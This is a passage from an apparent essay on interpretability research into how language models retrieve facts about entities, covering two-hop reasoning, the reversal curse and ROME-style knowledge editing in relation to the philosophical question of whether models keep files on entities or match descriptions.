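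Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, from the vector at the end of the description in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In the 40-layer Llama 2 model, when the answer was correct, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average. The answer, such as Yoko Ono, first appeared at the last position around layer 17. A model that looked up the song, found Lennon and then looked up his wife would show this order. But Lennon might be in the vector only because early layers enrich "Imagine" with its associations, and Biran and colleagues had no control like the plagiarist one to test for this.

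They attribute failures to the model finding the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact it needs. They tested this by back-patching, which means copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the model can use the intervening layers again. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of questions that a model had got wrong despite being able to answer both halves.

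A repair counted as successful if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. The result shows that the model often has what it needs to answer, but it doesn't show that one particular delay caused the failure. The timing of the bridge entity is also weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because the entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two.

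### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced a two-hop question in Claude 3.5 Haiku in more detail, using the same method as for Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the circuit they found, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of any capital. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features then together promote "Austin".

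Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

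The California features came from a prompt that never named California, yet they worked in a question about a different city. This is evidence of convergence, because the model apparently uses the same representation of a state whichever city leads to it. The experimenters sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the substituted features were for something other than a US state, so the later steps seem to work better with features for states than with those for other places.

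The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, as well as through Texas, perhaps because the two cities often occur together in text. To the extent that the model uses this direct path, it doesn't need to find Texas, so we can't tell from a correct answer alone which path mattered. The substitution is better evidence for the path through Texas, since an association between Dallas and Austin can't explain "Sacramento".

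The experiment still doesn't determine whether the Texas features work as a label or as a collection of properties that only Texas has.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failures using an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. The training data contained every fact on its own, but only some of the facts were used in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the fact needed for the last step had appeared in two-hop training, but it consistently failed if that fact had appeared only on its own.

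Their explanation is that the lower layers can learn a fact without the upper layers learning it. When a model learns "Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula" as a single fact, the lower layers can retrieve Lula, and the upper layers only have to turn her representation into the right output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers are used to retrieve Stevie Wonder, so the upper layers have to retrieve Lula, which they can't do if they haven't learned that fact. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that the step from layer 5 to the final output was almost perfectly linear for single facts but much less so for two-hop questions. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, with vectors instead of words as input, greatly improved the results, as did making the upper and lower halves of the network share weights.

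They also tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way in different contexts, by replacing its vector in a two-hop question with its vector from another fact and checking whether the answer was still correct. The answer was usually wrong early in training, but it was correct more and more often as the model learned to answer new two-hop questions.

If the model has files, its upper and lower layers act like separate filing cabinets. A description can lead the model to the right entity, but the model then looks for facts about it in the upper layers, where the requested fact may be missing. The entity's representation therefore passes the convergence test while the facts about it fail, because what the model can recall depends on whether it reached the entity by name or by description.

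Large models have a similar problem with facts they learn late. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments in which models were fine-tuned on invented facts. When two invented facts appeared in separate documents, models recalled each one perfectly but were no better than chance at combining them without written reasoning. They could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. This failure is serious on Goodman's account of files, because combining information from different occasions is one of the things files are supposed to explain.

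The most direct comparison of names and descriptions is in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). On one set of two-hop questions, models with 7–8 billion parameters answered 3–6% correctly when the question described a country, for example as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person, and 22–34% when it named the country. Shi then kept the description but replaced the vector at its last token with the vector for the country's name, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". This raised accuracy to 20–26% in early to middle layers but failed in late layers. The models could therefore do the rest of the task, but the description hadn't given them a suitable representation to start from.

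The size of the gap depends on the questions. On another 213 questions, the same kind of model answered 51–55% correctly without naming the bridge entity. In a fill-in-the-blank version of these questions, Shi put the vector for a different entity, such as another country, at the end of the description. The models then answered about the substituted entity in 57–68% of cases. Without the intervention, they answered correctly about the described entity in only 43–51%.

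This comes close to the selection test, since the description points to one entity and the inserted vector to another. But by the middle layers, the vector for "Japan" probably carries many of Japan's attributes as well as its name, so a model that matched properties would probably also answer about Japan. In one model, Shi's replacement with the right entity worked as early as layer 2, when there had been less time for enrichment. That fits somewhat better with the vector acting as a label.

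In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave a model something even more like a name. They designed three versions of a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. In these versions, the bridge entity enters the second loop as a token embedding, the form in which words normally enter the network. The test questions had bridge entities that appeared in no two-hop training example. Two of the three versions answered almost all of these questions, while a standard transformer and an ordinary looped one answered almost none. This success depended on training the model only to predict answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell.

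Sharing weights therefore doesn't guarantee success, although it helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because early layers also need input in a form they can use. Converting a description into something like a name provides that form, as expected if the stored facts are looked up by name.

Longer descriptions make the problem worse. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial chains of facts. With 500 entities and 20 relations, the models needed 10 times as many training questions for chains of three facts as for chains of two, and 100 times as many for chains of four. The models found the intermediate entities in order, each in a deeper layer than the last. Yao and colleagues also argue theoretically that the number of layers must grow with the length of the chain.

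Models can struggle to follow a chain of facts even when all the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models a few birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. No model with up to 8 billion parameters did reliably better than guessing among three years. Since the models didn't have to recall these facts from their weights, missing facts in the upper layers can't fully explain two-hop failures.

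### Current frontier models

Frontier models have become much better at such questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, but every model was near chance on four-hop questions.

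The bridge in many of these questions is a number. A model doesn't need a file on the number 86 to find the element with that atomic number, so the scores measure the ability to chain facts more than access to facts about people or places. Adding meaningless filler after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute.

In September 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, again without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every one. Four versions of one question have the same answer but replace more and more of the description with a name. The question starts from a city, follows a river to a capital, and then moves to the inventor the capital's airport is named after. It asks for the element whose atomic number is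 the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The birth city of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra's accuracy was three times as high with "Ulm" as with "the birth city of Albert Einstein", even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. Naming the Danube instead of Ulm made little difference, so not every description lowers accuracy. This is one question, with 20 or 50 attempts at each version, but it shows that a description can be harder to use than a name, even for a model that handles long chains well.

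According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra makes some use of looped layers, though OpenAI researchers said they had limited it. Subramani suggests that looping may give the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation of two-hop failures, and back-patching is a crude version of looping. No experiment has yet shown that looping caused Astra's improvement.

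### The reversal curse

A description can also fail because the model has learned a fact in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on statements about invented people. Some statements put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others started with a description, such as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and ended with the name, Uriah Hawthorne. The experimenters then gave the models either the name or the description and asked for the other. The largest GPT-3 model had the following accuracy:

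| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a person's name had come before their description in training, the model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the failure wasn't a general inability to reverse statements.

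Berglund and colleagues found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

This is a problem for description matching. "The son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" picks out Tom Cruise (she had only one son), and GPT-4's answer about his mother shows it had learned the connection. If it searched its records for whoever had the requested property, it should have found him. A filing system can fail this way, because someone who filed the fact under "Cruise" can't find it from "Pfeiffer" without searching every file. This seems to be the kind of case Goodman and Gray asked for, in which a relation between two people is in one person's file but missing from the other's.

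The results for Uriah Hawthorne count against a different claim, that names are special. The model could give his name when prompted with his description, but it couldn't give his description when prompted with his name. If it filed facts under names, we would expect the opposite. The description came before the name in the training text, and for these facts that order seems to matter more than which of the two is a name.

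The model had learned to produce Hawthorne's name after a certain phrase, and a phrase can serve as an address just as a single word can. Producing the name doesn't show that the model compared the description with what it knew about various people and picked the best match. Hawthorne doesn't exist, so the model had no other information about him to compare it with. It's also unclear whether fine-tuning created any record of Hawthorne, since separate associations between phrases would produce the same results.

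The asymmetry comes partly from training. Learning to predict the end of "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" can improve how a model gets from her name to the film, but it creates no comparable pressure to improve how the model gets from the film to her name. The three-part memory by Huang, Nichani and colleagues illustrates the difference, because it uses separate neurons to output the subject and the answer.

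Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved performance on reversed questions by also training models on text in reverse order, with chosen pieces such as names kept intact. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure partly to models representing an entity differently when they read about it than when they have to predict it. If they are right, a model can have two separate representations of Hawthorne. The curse therefore results from how models normally learn and represent facts, not from a logical limit on what a neural network can store.

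### Entities in context and objects without names

In ordinary text, writers often introduce an entity in one sentence and ask about it in another. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, using 1,742 facts, nine models and five languages. They might describe a person with an invented name who is travelling to a country on business, then ask which official language to use on local forms, rather than asking directly for the country's official language.

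Accuracy was generally lower than with direct questions. The drop was large for capitals, headquarters and native languages, but small for continents, perhaps because there are few continents to choose from. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models had smaller drops. Replacing the traveller's invented name with a real one had no consistent effect.

These prompts still name the country, so Liu and colleagues didn't test access by description alone. The model also has to connect the question to a country mentioned earlier, handle unusual wording and ignore irrelevant details, any of which could lower accuracy. Still, the result shows that a fact a model can recall under one prompt isn't always available under another, which is a mild failure of convergence. The failures are compatible with a single file that the model sometimes doesn't reach.

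In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models definitions of 200 objects without naming them, and tested whether the models' internal states contained information about each object's name before the models produced it. One test compared the vector after the description with vectors for the right name and ten control names. Another inserted the vector into a separate prompt to see which name the model produced. A third patched activations from the description into a prompt with no description and measured how much more probable the right name became.

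The similarity measure and patching both found information about the name for every model and every type of description, while the separate prompt stayed near chance. Patching worked much better when Cárdenas Piepereit transferred the vectors for the whole description instead of a single vector from the middle of the network. But transferring all the vectors is close to giving the model the description again, so the better result isn't good evidence that the model had already condensed the description into a representation of one object.

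The results apply only indirectly to entities, because the items were common nouns. "Hammock", from the example prompts, stands for a kind of object, so there is no individual to keep a file on. The vectors also came from just before the name, where the model is predicting it. Finding information about the name there doesn't show that the model would use the name to look up other facts. One could test this by describing a particular person without using any names, asking for a fact not in the description, and checking whether inserting the vector for the person's name improves the answer.

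### Are names just short descriptions?

On the selection test, the evidence favours retrieval by address over a general search for any entity that fits the description. Names often work better than descriptions of the same entity, and a vector derived from a name can make a model correctly answer a question it gets wrong when given a description. The clearest case of a unique property not being enough is GPT-4's difficulty in identifying Tom Cruise from a question about his mother.

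A descriptivist can reply that models have to resolve names too. Early layers must combine "Stevie" and "Wonder" and add information about him, much as they must work out who sang "Superstition". On this view, names and descriptions both lead to a vector that encodes properties, which later layers use to find the answer. Names work better only because they are short and appear often in training data. The descriptivist can add that being Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has almost no weight among the properties that models associate with Tom Cruise. Kripke's version of the cluster theory also allows some properties to have no weight.

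Greenblatt avoided phrases like "17th US president" in the two-hop questions because that phrase occurs so often before "Andrew Johnson" that a model may convert it into his name almost at once. If this is right, there is no sharp boundary between names and familiar descriptions, which supports part of this reply. But file retrieval doesn't require the label to be a name. If a model uses "17th US president" as a fixed phrase, without working out who followed the sixteenth, the phrase is a label that also happens to be true of Johnson.

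The part of the reply about frequency can be tested. Many more people have heard of "the captain of the Titanic" than of Edward John Smith. If models recall facts about him at least as well from the description as from his name, the usual advantage of names probably comes from familiarity. A second test could reword the description as "the man in command of the ship that hit an iceberg in 1912". A large drop in recall would suggest that the model retrieves the facts using the familiar phrase itself, while no drop would suggest that it uses what the words mean.

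The convergence test gives mixed results. California features from one question work in another, and in small models, vectors for the same entity become interchangeable across contexts, so different routes can lead to the same representation. But a model may not recall the same facts by every route, and under the strict version of the premise, even one fact that it can recall by name but not by description counts against a single file. Models often fail in this way on facts added by fine-tuning. They fail less often on facts from pretraining, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra suggests that in many of the remaining failures, the model has a record but has trouble reaching it.

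## Editing what is stored about an entity

An experimenter can change the city and several other facts that a model stores about the Eiffel Tower. If the model keeps a file on the tower, the name should still lead to that file, whereas a model that matches descriptions may retrieve a different record. Researchers can test whether retrieval is independent of the stored facts by using existing tools for changing single facts in a model's weights, which they developed mainly to correct false or outdated answers.

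### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes one matrix in one MLP sublayer, the matrix W_F that turns neuron activations into the sublayer's output. ROME treats this matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. A key here is the whole pattern of neuron activations at one position, not the input weights of a single neuron. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

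1. Compute the key. The model reads 50 short random texts, each followed by "Eiffel Tower". The average pattern of activations at the last token of the name is the key, k*.
2. Find the new value. An optimiser searches for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the sublayer's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
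3. Change the matrix so that k* now produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Writing W for the old matrix and Ŵ for the new one, the update is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes which activations tend to occur together. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves W k* + (v* − W k*) = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the result is

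Ŵ k = W k + s (v* − W k*), where s = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The number s is the share of the edit that another subject receives. If s is 0.05 for the Louvre, the sublayer's output for the Louvre moves by 5% of the change made for the Eiffel Tower.

The relation "is in" comes after the name, so it does not affect the key. The key ROME writes to depends only on the name and any text before it, so v* must encode that the new fact is about location.

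In examples on Meng and colleagues' project page, the edited GPT-J treats the Eiffel Tower as if it were in Rome when given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin. It also suggests places in Rome when given a prompt about sights near the tower. Later layers evidently use the new value for more than completing one sentence.

### Paraphrases and other subjects

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, which happened in 100% of cases for the original prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. To check for side effects, they asked about similar subjects that shared the old attribute. The right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

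These paraphrases reword the relation but keep the subject's name. They show that the edit isn't tied to one sentence, but not that it would work if the prompt used another name for the subject.

In one of their examples, editing one fact about a subject changed others. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Curie was still a famous scientist in the model's output, but his best-known discoveries had changed along with his field. That could be a sensible revision, since a physician would be less likely to discover radium. It could also mean that the edit had replaced much of what the model associated with him.

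### Aliases, descriptions and consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what else changes after an edit. In their example, the musician Prince gains an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They kept only successful edits and only test questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit. The table gives ROME's accuracy on GPT-2, averaged over three sets of facts. The figure for aliases is instead the lowest for any model and method.

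| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The new fact under an alias | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | at least 86.8% |
| The new fact under a description | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Facts about the new answer | Professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Logical consequences | Siblings of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5% |
| Unrelated facts about the same subject | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

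The alias result is what one would expect if two names led to one record. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much weaker effect in Llama 2. ROME succeeded in 100% of cases with the original name but in only about 61% when they rephrased it, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia". Yan and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable, whereas Cohen and colleagues accepted an answer that appeared anywhere in up to 20 generated tokens. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write the alternative names, some of which may have been less familiar than the aliases Cohen and colleagues took from the database Wikidata.

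Yan and colleagues trace the failures to the keys. On a normalised similarity scale where the original key scores 1, rephrased names generally scored below 0.4, and some were no closer than random keys. By the formula for s, an edit has little effect on such distant keys. When they added a small network that moves the keys for different versions of a name closer together, ROME's success rose from 61% to 88% on versions the network had seen in training and from 63% to 76% on new ones. So two names for one country can have separate keys at the layer ROME edits. Both names might still lead to a common record in a later layer, which an edit to the earlier layer would leave unchanged.

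Edits to a fact about an entity carry over less reliably to descriptions of the entity than to its aliases. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports informal tests, mostly on GPT-2. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model gave the new answer when the prompt contained her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt described her through one of her films. A similar edit to Jeff Bezos worked whenever his name appeared, but had mixed results when the prompt used "founder of Amazon" instead.

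This could happen even if the model has only one record of Darrieux. In a two-hop question, the model may identify her only after the layer that ROME edited, and then get her language from later layers. Cohen and colleagues' filter makes this explanation less certain for their results, since the model had answered correctly for each description before the edit. But it may have learned some of those answers directly, without identifying the person described.

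A model's failure to update the logical consequences of an edit is weaker evidence about whether it stores facts in files, because a system with a file for each entity could also change one record without updating what follows from it. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol. A family rule in the example makes Carol's spouse, Mary, Alice's mother, but the model still names Rose. *ChainEdit* proposes using logical rules to find such consequences and edit them too.

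Editing a fact about two entities can also change what the model writes when prompted about one entity but not the other. *But is it really in Rome* reports that the edited model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt names the tower. When the prompt starts from Rome, however, the model writes about the Colosseum, and when it starts from Paris, the model still places the Eiffel Tower there. Meng and colleagues say that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Goodman and Gray asked for this kind of result, although a model without files could produce it too.

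### When an edit damages the rest of the record

After a successful edit, the model kept only 37.6% of unrelated facts about the same subject. For example, it should still know who Prince's mother is after an edit to his siblings. This is the most worrying result for independence. ROME mostly leaves facts about other subjects intact, and much of the damage it does is to other facts about the subject it edits.

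ROME would probably cause this damage even in a model with files, because it replaces the layer's whole output for the name with v*, which is optimised to produce a single fact. Only the penalty on "Prince is a" protects anything else that the old output contained. The damage therefore doesn't by itself support descriptivism, though a descriptivist could argue that a bundle of properties should behave this way, since changing one property disturbs whatever held the others together.

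Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. In Llama, this beat ROME by 29 points on average across their tests. The model could make many of the right connections when the change was in the prompt, so some of the failures come from the editing method rather than from how the model organises its information.

Later studies tested edits that share a name. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once, on four models. With 100 facts about 100 different subjects, MEMIT succeeded in 99–100% of cases. When every fact was about "John Smith", its success rate fell to 27–38%.

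The cause is simple. All the facts about John Smith have the same key, k, but MEMIT computes a separate value for each. If one fact requires W k = v₁ and another requires W k = v₂, no matrix can satisfy both, and the least-squares compromise is the average of v₁ and v₂. Dong and colleagues solved part of the problem by searching for one value that makes all the facts about a subject probable together:

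v = argmin Σⱼ −log P(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

where s is the subject and each rⱼ is a relation with its new attribute oⱼ. This raised success to 51–71%. One vector at one address can therefore carry many attributes, which later layers can tell apart when the question specifies a relation. That looks much like a file, although the editing method put it there. The shared key follows from the attention mask and doesn't show that the model had a record of anyone called John Smith, a name with thousands of bearers.

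Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found the same problem with edits made one after another. Their dataset has 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. With ROME and MEMIT, a later edit weakened an earlier one much more when both were about the same subject, in which case their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1. Sharing a subject made little difference for fine-tuning and other methods that don't compute keys this way, though these methods were also less effective overall. The interference is therefore mainly evidence about editors like ROME and MEMIT. A model that learns normally can acquire several facts about John Smith without each new one erasing the last.

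Research from 2026 treats editing facts about an entity as an unsolved problem. *ALOE* (2026) separates the question of what to add to the model's activations (the write problem) from the question of which activations should receive it (the address problem). For example, an edit to a person's birthplace should change the answer however the question is worded, but leave answers about the person's employer unchanged. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weight-editing methods do far worse in realistic settings than on single edits, while methods that look up the new facts in an external store remain reliable.

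A model edited with a whole passage may also still fail to recall individual facts from it. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the example of a passage that says Bruce McDaniel composed the score for *Stranger Things*. After one such edit, Llama 3.1 answered *Game of Thrones* instead. The answer was of the right type, but the model could not read each fact from the passage as it would from a file.

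### What the addresses respond to

A descriptivist could also question whether ROME's address is a label. By the middle layers, the subject representation already contains attributes, so the key might reflect those attributes as well as the name. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys were close to those of particular subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan ended with "Kobe" and came from a passage about career assists. The closest match for the BMW Z3, a sports car, ended with "Toyota Celica" and came from a passage about a race.

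These pairs share properties but not names, as description matching would predict. However, the search was large enough to find some close matches for almost any key, so the examples don't show how much the properties matter compared with the name. *But is it really in Rome*, on LessWrong, reports that an edit to "cheese" had no effect on the French word "fromage" but sometimes changed answers about cheddar and other cheeses. The key seems to depend partly on the word and partly on its associations.

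In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on models that accept pictures, changing which name goes with a record. For example, an edited model shown a picture of Joe Biden should identify him as Donald Trump and answer further questions as if he were Trump. After fine-tuning, LLaVA gave the new name 99.4% of the time. But when asked for a fact about the person in the picture, such as his university, it still gave the original person's answer in 72.3% of cases, compared with 92.2% before the edit.

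The edit also changed answers to questions without a picture. When asked in words for the original person's full name, LLaVA gave the new person's name in 99.1% of cases. It scored 26.1% on this test before the edit, so the measure is imperfect, but the increase is large. The picture apparently still led to Biden's record, where the edit had replaced his name and left much of the rest intact. This is some evidence for independence, because the record survived a change to an important entry.

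Fine-tuning only the part of LLaVA that processes images caused no such confusion. It reduced answers about the original person to 51.2% and raised answers about the new one from 40.4% to 54.6%. Changing which record the model retrieves for a picture therefore seems to differ from changing the name inside a record, even though both make the model call the man Trump.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

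In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success shows that the facts were stored in the edited layer. They used 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered, then edited the fact at different layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

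Tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them gave similar results.

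Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that several other layers supply. This is compatible with Yan and colleagues' point that ROME adds a new term to the matrix and leaves the old associations in place. The edit would then override the stored information rather than correct it.

This objection removes one argument for file retrieval. ROME treats an MLP sublayer as a store addressed by name, and it writes facts in that form. Its success shows that a model can use such a store, but not that ordinary training produced one. The objection also weakens some evidence against file retrieval. If an edit made under "Danielle Darrieux" doesn't change the model's answers when she is described rather than named, that may be because the old fact is still in layers the edit didn't touch.

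Hase and colleagues still accept that the last token of the subject's name has a special role, since ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Tests of aliases, descriptions and unrelated facts also remain useful because they measure how the whole model behaves after an edit, regardless of which layer stored the original fact. They can support conclusions about how the model accesses facts, as long as the experimenter can distinguish the model's own organisation from damage caused by the edit.

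### A direct test of independence

A direct test would replace most of what a model associates with a person and then check whether the person's names still lead to one record. Mark Twain would suit this test because his real name, Samuel Clemens, has no words in common with his pen name. An experimenter could edit the model using only the name "Mark Twain", giving him Claude Monet's birthplace, nationality, profession, famous works and place of death. The edits would leave some facts unchanged, including that Twain's wife was called Olivia, whereas Monet's first wife was called Camille.

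The useful questions are about the facts that the experimenter didn't change under each name, and the changed facts under the name that the edits never used:

- If both names lead to one file, Samuel Clemens should now also be a painter born in Paris, and his wife should still be Olivia under either name.
- If the model selects a record by its properties, "Mark Twain" should now fit Monet's record better than his own, and the model should start to say that his wife was Camille.
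- If the model has separate associations for each name, Clemens should still be an American writer born in Missouri.

The experimenter should make the changes one at a time and repeat all the questions after each. A sudden switch from Olivia to Camille after the sixth change would suggest a weighted cluster of properties, while a gradual decline into unrelated names would suggest damage. Changing the same number of facts about someone else would show how much damage to expect. The experimenter should also repeat the test after training the model on ordinary texts about the altered Twain, because ROME's dependence on the exact name could make one file look like two.

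The model must connect the names Twain and Clemens before the edits begin, or an edit's failure to carry over from one name to the other would be uninformative. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for editing methods, includes a suitable test of whether a model recognizes that two descriptions refer to the same entity. Repeating this test after the edits would show whether the model still treats Twain and Clemens as one man.

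No one seems to have published this experiment. Cohen and colleagues tested aliases, but after changing only one fact. Dong and colleagues changed up to 100 facts under one name, but they didn't test an alias, and the name, "John Smith", doesn't refer to anyone in particular. Wu and colleagues changed the name that went with a picture but didn't change the person's other attributes.

Current editing methods may also destroy too many other facts for the test to work. If each edit preserved 37.6% of the unrelated facts about its subject, as ROME did on average in GPT-2, and the losses were independent, two edits would preserve about 14% (0.376² ≈ 0.14). The model would probably lose the fact about Olivia long before the edits made Twain much like Monet, whether or not it had a file on Twain.
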